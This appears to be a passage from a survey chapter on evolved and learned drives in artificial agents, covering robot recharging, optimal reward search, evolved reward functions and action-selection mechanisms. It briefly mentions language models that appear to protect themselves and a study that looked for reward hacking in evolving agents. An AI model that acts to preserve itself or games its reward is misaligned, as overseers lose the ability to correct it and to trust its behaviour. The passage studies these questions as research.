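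The closest counterpart to the recharging habit evolved in a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. Agents that strayed onto land often failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass there. This slowly moved biomass out of the sea and starved the remaining agents. In a typical run without a compass, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, after about 150,000 steps some agents began to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead, and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted until the run ended at 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behavior *mining*, and count it as having evolved once the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak.

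They then ran the beach world 192 times, in two sizes, with and without a compass. Populations died out in 135 runs and developed mining in 68, so some did both. A statistical model of the timing gives these effects:

| Change | Rate at which mining appears | Rate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a compass | 35 times higher (95% interval 14–89) | 3% of the rate without one |
| 512 × 512 cells instead of 128 × 128 | 6 times higher (3.6–10) | 4% of the rate in the small world |

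Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world has an advantage only because it amounts to many small worlds side by side. They compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area, starting resources and number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and none of their populations died out, whereas many of the populations in small worlds went extinct before 2 million steps. The number of agents at the start made little difference, because populations in worlds of the same size soon grew or shrank to about the same level. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains that a larger population is more likely to survive something harmful early on and has more time to recover.

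Vision led to another behaviour that nobody had specified. In an all-water world where agents could kill and eat one another, those with vision attacked less often and more accurately. In the largest world they killed 0.73 agents per attack, against 0.24 for blind agents. In the smallest worlds blind agents killed at least as many per attack, partly, it seems, because they sometimes crowded together and were easy to hit.

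These worlds have no fitness function, but the experimenters still decided what an agent needs to reproduce, how fast energy grows and how much damage an attack does. When they halved the damage, agents attacked less. When biomass was too scarce at the start, mining became unreliable and extinction more common. People can influence what evolves in such a world only through its rules, and they find out the effect by running it.

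### Does the robot want to recharge?

One can argue that the Khepera "wants" to recharge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) turns this into a measurement by modelling what the system would do if it were pursuing a given goal, then scoring how well the model predicts what it actually does. By this standard, "wants" is justified in the original arena, because that one word lets us predict that the robot will avoid the charger when its battery is full and approach it when the battery is low, from many starting points and by different routes.

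The idea that the robot wanted charge predicts its behavior less well once the light moves. A robot that wanted charge and found none under the light should eventually try the rest of the arena, but this one kept circling near the light until it stopped. The rule "when the battery is low, go to the light and stay until the battery is full" is nearly as short and fits all the tests, including the one with the disabled charger. The evolved target was probably the light, or dark floor near a light, which coincided with charge only because the experimenters had put them together. The same problem arises with the green-seeking forager in an arena where all the food is green.

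The starting positions from which the robot missed the charger are weaker evidence against its having a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do given its abilities, so an agent can pursue a goal fully and still fail. A robot with two crude light sensors could miss a charger by 3 cm just because its sensing is poor.

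A better way to tell a goal from a reflex is to stop an action from producing its usual result and see whether the agent tries something else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this kind of adaptation a condition of agency and excludes thermostats because they lack it. The individual Khepera also does poorly on this test, since it didn't change strategy when the light was moved or the charger was dead. Ashby's homeostat, which kept changing its settings until it had cancelled a reversed connection, arguably does better. Ackley and Littman's agents might too, because they could learn to stop approaching something that no longer raised their evaluation.

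The population of Kheperas, by contrast, passes easily, since it found the charger again within 20 generations. Whether "the system" adapted depends on whether we mean one robot or the whole lineage. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that any system with inputs and outputs can be described as if it had a goal, and that calling it adaptive depends on a choice of reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This seems too pessimistic for practical purposes. Observers who disagree about whether the robot "wants" anything can still agree on where it will go when somebody moves the lamp, which is what a person trying to control it needs to know.

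The same question applies to the mining agents, and results from different terrains suggest an answer. Bejjani and colleagues tried four other terrains with four runs each. With a compass, mining evolved in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. It evolved in three of four runs beside a channel and in two of four around a lake, where no such simple rule works. The networks have no memory, so an agent can't recall the way it came. This looks more like a compass rule that thirst switches on than a general ability to find water, though four runs per terrain is very little evidence. A direct test would be to move the sea to the other side of a world full of experienced miners. Until somebody changes which actions keep them running, the same doubt applies to language models that appear to protect themselves.

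## Searching for the reward that makes an agent fittest

The Khepera and the mining agents inherited finished controllers and did not learn during their lives. If an agent does learn, selection can act on the reward it learns from, much as it acted on the evaluation networks of Ackley and Littman's agents. Batali and Grundy's agents benefited from overrating a neutral state, so the best reward to inherit may not be an accurate measure of fitness. An experimenter can test this by running the same learning agent with thousands of different reward functions and recording which one produces the highest fitness.

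Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. It requires a learner $A$, a set of reward functions that the learner could be born with, a range of environments $E$, and a fitness function $F$ that scores a whole lifetime $h$. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness. In the notation of Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, this is

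$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\{F(h)\}$

To test each candidate reward function, the experimenter gives it to a newborn learner, puts the learner in a randomly drawn environment, and scores its fitness over a whole lifetime of learning. The experimenter repeats this in many environments and averages the scores. The optimal reward function can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly, since that is one of the candidates, but it may do better.

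### Hungry and thirsty

The agent in their first experiment lives on a 6 by 6 grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their positions differ between environments but stay the same throughout the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, and its moves sometimes fail. Eating stops hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Eating has no effect while the agent is thirsty.

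Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it. The agent learns by Q-learning, and its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations. This was the best:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
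| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness had a thirst penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked sharply when the penalty was 0.04.

The penalty helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback on drinking. With a reward for fitness alone, the agent has to drink, reach the food before it is thirsty again, and eat before Q-learning has any value to pass back towards the water. If the food is ten steps away, even an agent that walks straight there arrives in time on only about 35% of trips ($0.9^{10}$), and a newborn agent succeeds less often because it wanders. With the penalty, the agent can learn to drink before it has linked water to food. It then spends more time able to eat, which gives it more chances to learn the rest of the sequence.

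A larger penalty for thirst makes drinking too attractive. Suppose again that the food is ten steps away, that every move succeeds, and that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty. An average round trip then takes 16.5 steps and brings about 3.5 meals, which add 1.75 in reward at 0.5 each. The agent also spends about five more steps thirsty than it would if it stayed at the water and drank whenever thirst returned. At a penalty of 0.04, those steps subtract 0.2, so the trip is worthwhile. At a penalty of 0.4, they subtract 2.0, and the agent gets more reward by never leaving the water. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward function did, but agents with those functions ate too little.

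The penalties for hunger matter too. The simplest fitness-based reward, positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. All estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger soon makes each action the agent tries look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, and it keeps exploring. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect. The two values for the not-hungry states are harder to interpret, because it seems odd to reward a meal more when the agent is thirsty. However, these states are rare, and Singh and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of thirst.

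Inheritance and learning have the same roles here as in Batali and Grundy's simplest world. The inherited reward function encodes that water is useful, which is true in every environment. Each agent learns for itself where the water is, and ends up going back and forth between the two corners.

### Boxes worth opening when they are empty

In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat the food before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step and then contains new food. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't raise its fitness during that time.

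The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box and −0.05 for most other hungry states, which made opening boxes mildly attractive even when they were empty. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, then ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contained food. They mostly ended up waiting beside one box, although going back and forth between the two usually brings more meals. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents did not stop to eat.

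An observer would probably call the early behaviour play. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when an animal does something for its own sake, and extrinsic when it does it for a result such as food. Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference is one of degree. Eating is much more closely connected to reproductive success than play is, but an animal can inherit a reward for either if that reward helped its ancestors.

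### Rewards that make up for a weak learner

An agent that understood its world perfectly would not need a reward for drinking, because it could work out that water leads to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the best reward differs from the designer's own goal because the learner is limited, and that how it differs depends on the limitation.

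One experiment used a simulated bird in a 3 by 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, all actions look equally good and the bird chooses at random.

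Sorg and colleagues added a second reward of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If it took that action one step ago, the bonus is 0; after 20 steps it is 0.95. With this bonus, the bird moves systematically through the corridors until the worm comes within its planning range. The researchers then searched for the best mixture of the two rewards at each planning depth.

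With a planning depth of zero, the bird acts at random whatever its reward, so the bonus makes no difference. With a depth of eight or more, it can plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward does better than simply rewarding worms. At depths in between, the bonus helps a great deal, and at some of them it helps at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The gain was even larger for a bird that could plan as far ahead as necessary but could see the worm only when standing on it. This bird learns a model of the world in which food stays where it last found some, so it gets stuck. Over lives of 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues report these averages:

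| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Worms only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture | 408.7 |

The best mixture gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Anyone who inferred the designer's purpose from these weights would conclude that the bird was built to explore, but the designer only wanted it to eat worms. The mixture only partly made up for the bird's inability to keep track of which corridors it had already searched. In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird ate about 65% as many worms as one that could.

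In another of their worlds, the bird cannot tell two cells in a dark room apart. When rewarded only for eating worms, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions were often wrong. With that reward, the bird went around the room instead of through it and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the worms-only reward and 0.0903 for the best bird that avoided the room. A reward tuned in a different world, where a strong wind was the problem, worked equally well. This suggests that one reward may suit several environments, though Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

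They conjecture that the advantage disappears as the limits do. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) state as a result that an agent with unlimited capability gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. A reward that suits a weak learner may therefore not suit a stronger one. For example, a bird that can see every worm has no use for a strong taste for novelty. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results don't show how much harm keeping an old reward would do.

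Engineers often speed up learning with *shaping rewards*, extra rewards designed to leave the best possible behaviour unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that these do little for an agent that can never reach that behaviour. Such an agent, like the bird that can't see the worm, needs a reward that permanently changes how it behaves.

All of these experiments leave out the computing time that the search takes. Bratman and colleagues asked whether a designer with a fixed amount of computing time per decision should spend some of it on finding a better reward, or all of it on planning. Dividing the time worked better in several small worlds and in the board game Othello. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced exhaustive search with a method that improves the reward in small steps while the agent is running.

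### Robots that inherit rewards

Singh and colleagues compared every candidate reward from outside their agents' world, but in nature rewards have to evolve among animals that compete for the same food. Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and colleagues in Japan studied this in hardware with wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents. A Cyber Rodent could recharge from battery packs and "mate" by exchanging software with another robot over an infrared link. It learned separate behaviours for foraging and mating, and a small neural network chose between them, partly according to the battery level.

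A few robots are too small a population for evolution, so Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, gave each robot a subpopulation of virtual agents that took turns using its body. The agents' reward functions evolved, as did the settings of their learning algorithm and the network that chose between behaviours. Agents did not inherit the behaviours. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of method inefficient because every generation loses what the previous one learned.

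Uchibe and Doya also tried dividing the rewards differently between designer and evolution. They specified rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating, and treated them as constraints the robot had to satisfy. Evolution supplied a further reward for the robot to pursue within those constraints. A designer who cares most about ruling out certain behaviour might prefer this arrangement, since the evolved reward can't override the constraints as long as the learning algorithm enforces them.

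### How food supply shapes evolved rewards

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let the whole reward function evolve, with no constraints and no fitness score. Between 100 and 200 simulated agents push themselves around a flat, walled world and eat by touching food. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce at each step and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its reward function:

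$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$

Here $n$ is the number of food items eaten on that step and $|a|$ is the strength of the agent's movement. The two weights start near zero and stay fixed for life. Every newborn begins with a random controller and has to learn everything else from this reward. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and Kanagawa and Doya made five runs for each world they tried:

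| World | Food eaten per agent per step | Evolved reward for food | Evolved reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0010 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, food sparser | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller, food denser | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear pattern |
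| Food clustered in the centre | 0.0039 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food that moves from corner to corner | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya expected a reward for food and a small penalty for movement to evolve, since the penalty would save energy. They were surprised that a strong reward for movement could also persist. They guess that this reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it may make experienced foragers waste energy.

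In the table, plentiful food also appears to weaken selection on rewards. If an agent can live well without learning much, a poor reward function does it little harm. The comparison between the baseline and the moving food is the most informative because agents ate about equally often in both worlds. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in the reward for movement. However, each world had only five runs, so we can't infer much from a split of two against three about how often each outcome would occur.

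Evolution did not reliably produce sensible rewards for other kinds of food. Kanagawa and Doya added a poor food that gave a fifth of the normal energy and, in a separate experiment, a poisonous one that cost energy. Agents could distinguish both from normal food. The reward for normal food was still strongly positive, but the reward for poor food ranged from negative to positive. In most runs, agents even evolved a positive reward for poison, though a smaller one than for normal food. Selection had apparently determined the reward that mattered most, while the others drifted. Batali and Grundy's agents had similarly inaccurate evaluations of states that their predictions never included.

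The experimenters also had to adjust the world before any of this could evolve. In ten test runs with the final rates of energy use, no population died out. When the experimenters increased the energy agents used just to stay alive by 50%, 30% of populations died out within about a million steps, and when they doubled it, 90% did.

### Rewards that change from mother to child

Mutation changes rewards slowly. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a faster method in which a mother's experience changes the rewards her children inherit. His agents, called Ents, live among edible plants in a simulated 3D world and share one neural network that keeps learning from all the agents' experience. At the start they get a reward of 1 for reproducing, 0.3 per unit of food, and 0.3 for picking up a coin. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time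 and energy.

Each Ent inherits these reward values and an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When an Ent gives birth, the program compares the reward she has collected with the expected amount for her age. If she has collected more coin reward than expected, the program slightly raises her reward value for coins and also raises the expectation. If she has collected less, it lowers both. It does the same for every other reward except pain, which stays fixed, and then gives her child a copy of the updated values and expectations.

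Under this rule, an Ent that collects many coins passes on a greater liking for them. But Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer children, so most births are to mothers who collected relatively few, and the average reward for coins falls.

Bailey then flooded the world with coins. At a constant supply, populations always survived 30 coins per ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more. In the main experiment the supply started at 10 and rose steadily, reaching either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, halfway through the run. In some conditions, genes for traits such as body size and lifespan could evolve too. These are the numbers of populations that survived:

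| What could change | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards only postponed the collapse, because Ents became better at collecting coins. When rewards could change, the value of a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, and Ents stopped leaving food or mates to collect one. Bailey suggests that evolving genes did harm in the faster version because unlucky combinations shrank the population before its rewards could adjust.

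He also gave the coins real effects. When they worked as vitamins, supplying energy and making reproduction more likely, the reward for them rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the reward for ordinary food fell sharply. When they were mildly poisonous and the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations learned to avoid them. No population survived when the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster. These populations responded to harm much more clearly than Kanagawa and Doya's did, perhaps because the poison threatened the whole population here, whereas their agents could evidently eat some without much harm.

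Because behaviour affects the rewards that children inherit, a population could in principle evolve higher and higher rewards for whatever it already does. Bailey looked for this form of reward hacking under stable conditions and found no systematic increase in rewards. He suspects that the need to survive limits it, but leaves open what would happen in a more complex world.

The main result has both good and bad implications for controllability. Bailey chose coins to be pointless, so the Ents succeeded by abandoning them. But if a designer had built the Ents to collect coins, the same process would have removed nine-tenths of the reward for doing so. Only the value for pain was guaranteed to last, because the program kept it fixed.

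### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now propose the candidate rewards. In Eureka, a system released in 2023 by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated robot task and a description of the goal, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The system trains a new controller with each one, scores the controllers on a fitness measure supplied by people, and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes an improved batch. These rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested.

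This is essentially the hungry-thirsty search with better-chosen candidates. Singh and colleagues could try every candidate because their reward function had only four numbers. A reward for a robot hand may combine many terms in too many ways to try them all, but a language model can start with plausible combinations based on what it has learned about similar problems.

REvolve, which Rishi Hazra and colleagues presented in 2025, also has a language model combine and mutate reward programs, but it uses human preferences instead of a fitness formula. People compare examples of the resulting behaviour, and their preferences decide which programs survive. The tasks were driving, humanoid walking and handling objects with a robot hand, where people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than define it.

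### Somebody still chooses the fitness function

None of these searches can correct a badly chosen fitness function. Bratman and colleagues state that the optimal reward problem assumes the designer's objective is already known, unlike methods that try to infer an objective from a person's behaviour or answers. If a designer wants healthy birds but measures fitness by worms eaten, a thorough search will find the reward that makes the birds eat the most worms, even if overeating harms them.

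Asking people to judge behaviour, as in REvolve, removes the need for a fitness formula. But the method is only as good as their judgement, and they may miss a fault that does not show in the examples they see. Implicit fitness also needs no formula, but it gives the designer less control over the result. Kanagawa and Doya set the food supply and the energy used by movement, then had to find out which rewards those settings favoured. Bailey argues that even a complete list of the evolved rewards would not reveal what they are for. A high reward for eating might persist because it keeps a population fed, or because eating everything in reach drives out a competitor.

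Other researchers look for a single reward that would be useful in any environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several, including *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Empowerment needs no task-specific fitness function, but an agent that pursues it may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states. Someone has to specify what the agent was supposed to do before anyone can decide whether that is a failure.

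## Two needs in one body: experiments on drive conflict

The hungry-thirsty agent of Singh and colleagues needed water only because it couldn't eat while thirsty. Most animals die if they neglect either food or water, and so does the agent in the *two-resource problem*, which has to keep both its energy and its water above zero although food and water are in different places. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* describes this problem as a standard, minimally complex test of action selection, and uses a version in which the two needs are energy and social contact.

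### Dithering, persistence and opportunism

Suppose both deficits grow by 1 on every step, and the agent dies if either reaches 100. A bite of food or a sip of water takes one step and removes 5 from the matching deficit. The food and water are 10 steps apart.

An agent that follows the obvious rule of serving whichever deficit is larger can die while food and water are still plentiful. In one example, the agent arrives at the food with a food deficit of 22 and a water deficit of 20. One bite changes these to 18 and 21, so it leaves for the water. It gets there with deficits of 28 and 31, takes one sip, and turns back. Each round takes 22 steps, which add 22 to each deficit, while the bite removes only 5 from the food deficit and the sip only 5 from the water deficit. After just over 100 steps, the agent dies on its way back to the food.

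Researchers call this kind of switching *dithering*. The remedy is *persistence*, which Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, defines as continuing to serve a need after it has stopped being the most important one, because changing to another has a cost. If the agent spends $n$ steps at each site, a round lasts $20 + 2n$ steps and removes $5n$ from each deficit. To survive indefinitely it needs

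$5n \ge 20 + 2n$

so $n$ must be at least 7. Seven steps at each site add 34 to each deficit and remove up to 35. One way to get this behaviour is to make the agent stay until the other deficit is at least 16 larger.

That margin works only at this distance. If the sites are 20 steps apart, the agent has to stay 14 steps at each, but with a margin of 16 it still leaves after about seven. It dies within 200 steps, although it has the same needs and rule as the agent that survived.

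An agent can also be too persistent. If it passes a berry bush on its way to the water, stopping for a bite takes one step, whereas coming back later might take 20. Using such an opportunity while another need is more urgent is called *opportunism*. An agent needs both persistence and opportunism, but too much opportunism makes it dither again.

### How simple a rule can be

The biologist David McFarland and his colleague Emmet Spier studied robots that have to alternate between working and refuelling. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997) and a companion paper from the same year, they examined how well an agent could manage with a simple rule. The agent multiplies its deficit in each resource by the strength of the cue for that resource, meaning how available it seems, and serves the need with the largest product.

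This rule works well in the example above. If the cue is 1 for the site where the agent is standing and 0.5 for the other, the agent leaves the food only when its food deficit has fallen below half its water deficit. With the sites 10 steps apart, it settles into stays of six or seven steps, and neither deficit goes above 45. With the sites 20 steps apart, its stays lengthen to 13 or 14 steps, and the deficits level off at about 80. The stays lengthen because longer walks make both deficits larger, and an agent with larger deficits has to eat for longer before its food deficit falls below half its water deficit.

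The agent sticks to its choice without memory, a plan or any term for persistence in the rule. Once it sets off, the cue ahead gets stronger and the cue behind gets weaker, so it doesn't turn round halfway. It will also stop at the berry bush if it is hungry enough. But if no water is in sight, the cue for water is zero, which makes the product zero, and the agent will never look for water however thirsty it is.

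### Five mechanisms in one world

Toby Tyrrell, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, built a much harder test. His simulated animal lives on a 25 by 25 grid for up to ten days of 500 steps each. It faces thirteen problems, including finding food and water, keeping clean, staying warm, avoiding predators, getting back to its den by nightfall and finding mates. It often misperceives things and can get lost. Its score is the number of times it mates, so surviving longer helps only by giving it more chances to mate.

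Tyrrell put different action-selection mechanisms in charge of this animal. None of them learned. He gave each 6,600 runs, spread over four versions of the world:

| Mechanism | How it chooses | Mean matings per life |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | Every need adds to the scores of the actions that would help it, and the action with the best score wins | 8.31 |
| Drives | The need with the strongest drive controls the body | 6.23 |
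| Rigid hierarchy | One option wins at each level, from the need down to the action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's hydraulic model | Like drives, but the tendency to act builds up over time, like water in a tank | 2.71 |
| Maes's behaviour network | Activation spreads among behaviours until one that is possible now passes a threshold | 0.25 |

The difference between drives and the rigid hierarchy is small enough to be chance. The other gaps are not.

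The drives mechanism first used deficits alone, and the animal dithered and walked straight over good food. Tyrrell then changed the strength of the drive for water to

$0.95 \times (\text{deficit} + \text{deficit} \times \text{cue})$

and used cues for several other needs too. An animal that isn't thirsty still has no reason to drink, but a very thirsty one now searches even when it can't perceive or remember any water. If hunger follows the same formula, an animal with a food deficit of 0.6 and no food nearby has a hunger drive of 0.57. With a water deficit of only 0.4 but water at its feet, its thirst drive is 0.76, so it stops to drink. The dithering disappeared.

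In the model named after the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, a deficit controls how fast the tank fills, not how full it is. The animal's urge to drink could therefore be strong when it needed little water and weak when it needed a lot. Tyrrell noted that this animal's behaviour seemed more single-minded and purposeful than any other's, but it mated less than half as often as the animal with simple drives.

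### Why Maes's network failed

Pattie Maes at MIT designed the behaviour network so that sensible choices would emerge without a central decision-maker. In Maes (1989), *How to Do the Right Thing*, each module is a competence, such as drinking or approaching water, with a list of conditions that must hold before it can run. Perceptions activate the modules that can run now, and goals activate the modules that would achieve them. A module that can't run yet passes activation back to modules that would make its conditions true, which lets the network do some planning.

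That last feature causes trouble when an animal is equally hungry and thirsty and is standing on food with water in sight. "Drink" can't run yet, so it activates "approach water", which in turn activates "drink", and each keeps raising the other. "Eat" can run immediately, so it has no other behaviour to exchange activation with. In a simplified case of this kind, Tyrrell calculated that the approach behaviour overtakes the eating behaviour within five rounds of spreading. The animal then walks away from its food. The network also resets the chosen behaviour's activation to zero after each action, which makes a second bite less likely.

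Tyrrell tried four versions of the network and many parameter settings, but the problem remained. In *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994), he again attributed the failures to how the mechanism computes its choices. He acknowledged that Maes had reported good results on planning problems, which usually involve fewer competing needs.

### Combining needs instead of choosing one

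A free-flow hierarchy, an idea that Tyrrell took from the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton, combines the drives' scores for each action before choosing one. Suppose an animal has a cliff to the north and food to the west. If the strongest drive takes over, the animal flees south. A free-flow controller lowers the score for going north and raises the score for going west, so the animal avoids the cliff and gets the food.

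With Tyrrell's first version of this controller, the animal never mated. Almost every need gave it some reason to move, so moving always scored higher than eating, drinking or mating, and the animal spent its whole life walking. He fixed this by penalising actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain, and by changing how preferences were added up so that many weak ones could not easily outweigh one strong one. The best and worst results in his study came from the same basic design, with the same needs.

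This makes the ranking less reliable as a judgment of whole families of mechanisms. Tyrrell set the parameters by hand, and he called such comparisons fairly weak evidence. He put more trust in the faults he could explain, such as the runaway activation in Maes's network.

### A simpler controller does about as well

Joanna Bryson replied with a controller in the same world, described in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. The controller is essentially a list of behaviours in order of priority. At each step, the highest behaviour whose conditions hold alone controls the body. Fleeing from predators comes first, then mating, with finding food much further down.

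Bryson began with a program that only pursued mates. The animal lived less than half a day on average but mated about twice, eight times the score of Maes's network. An animal that ignores most of its needs can evidently score higher than one that balances them badly.

The finished controller produced these mean scores, compared with Tyrrell's free-flow hierarchy:

| World | Bryson, normal food | Free-flow, normal food | Bryson, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
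|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Bryson's controller did better in three of the four worlds when food was at normal levels, but its overall lead was not statistically significant. It was clearly better overall when food was scarce. It was also far simpler, with 26 thresholds compared to the other controller's 264 weights.

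The comparison slightly favored Bryson, who had a published score to beat and chose six of the thresholds by running 4,400 trials with random settings, which raised the average score by 25%. Nobody ran a similar search for the free-flow hierarchy. Still, the results count against Tyrrell's view that a good mechanism must take every need into account until the final choice. Ignoring some information can be worthwhile if it makes the controller easier to design.

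The six thresholds, which governed decisions such as when to flee and when to seek shelter, were also hard to interpret. Bryson tried to work out their effects with a linear regression but could not, because the effects were neither linear nor independent. A designer who lowered the threshold for fleeing could not tell from that number alone whether the animal would mate more or less. In the priority list, looking around for predators ranked above finding food, but after each look the controller suspended this behavior for at least five cycles so that lower-priority behaviors could run.

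### Selection without a selection module

Anil Seth, at the University of Sussex, questioned whether an agent needs any mechanism for choosing between behaviours. In *Evolving action selection and selective attention without actions, attention, or selection* (1998), he argued that Tyrrell and Maes had built an observer's labels, such as "find food", into the animal as parts. In his view, eating and fleeing are patterns that an observer picks out from an agent's interaction with its surroundings. He later wrote in *The ecology of action selection* (2007) that "Animals do not choose between behaviours per se".

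His simulated agent has two wheels and three pairs of sensors, one pair each for food, water and deadly traps. Nine links run from the sensors on each side directly to the wheel on that side. Each link turns a sensor reading into a push forwards or backwards, and the pushes add up at the wheel. The links do not affect one another, and all are always active.

The agent also has two batteries, one for food and one for water. Each holds 200 units and loses one per step. A battery's level can change the strength of a link, and evolution determines which battery affects which link. The link from the food sensor may therefore depend on the water battery. The fitness function adds

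$F = \dfrac{B_1 + B_2}{400}$

for every step the agent is alive, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the battery levels, and a life lasts at most 800 steps. In populations of 100, fit agents consistently evolved in about 200 generations, Seth reports.

Seth put an evolved agent whose two batteries were both half full between a cluster of three food items and a cluster of three water items. It slowed briefly, went to the food, collected all three items, and then went back for the water. In another run, it visited one food item and then made a detour to another nearby. An observer would call the first behaviour persistence and the second opportunism, but no part of the agent corresponds to either.

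Seth's problem was easier than the standard one, however. One touch refills a battery completely, so his agent never has to stay anywhere and loses little by leaving early. It also dies only when *both* batteries are empty, so it could survive on food alone, though with a lower score. His results show that direct links are enough to produce well-ordered behaviour, but not that they would be enough for Tyrrell's thirteen problems.

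### Hormones and a rival

Another agent can change how needs compete. In the mid-2000s, Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero put two robots in an arena to compete for the same two resources. They added a hormone-like signal that depended on a robot's internal state and altered what the robot perceived, without changing the mechanism for choosing between needs.

Suppose such a signal rises as a robot's deficits become critical and makes the robot less sensitive to its rival. A slightly hungry robot gives way if the rival is at the food, but a starving one hardly registers the rival and pushes in. Someone who had tested the robot only when it was well fed would call it timid, and could not have predicted from the weight on hunger that it would push in when starving. Experiments with two small robots can show that this works, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be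 elsewhere.

In these experiments, an agent's behaviour depended not only on its drives but also on how far apart things were, what it could perceive, what it had just done and which other agents were present. A designer therefore may not be able to set an agent's priorities just by weighting its drives, and Seth's agents had no separate hunger weight to set. The safer way to find out an agent's priorities is to vary its deficits and surroundings one at a time and record what it does, as Floreano and Mondada did with their Khepera's battery.

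### Several reward terms in one learner

Learned agents have a similar problem when their reward combines several terms, as the hungry-thirsty agent's did. A small change in one term's weight can have an abrupt effect, and a large change can have none.

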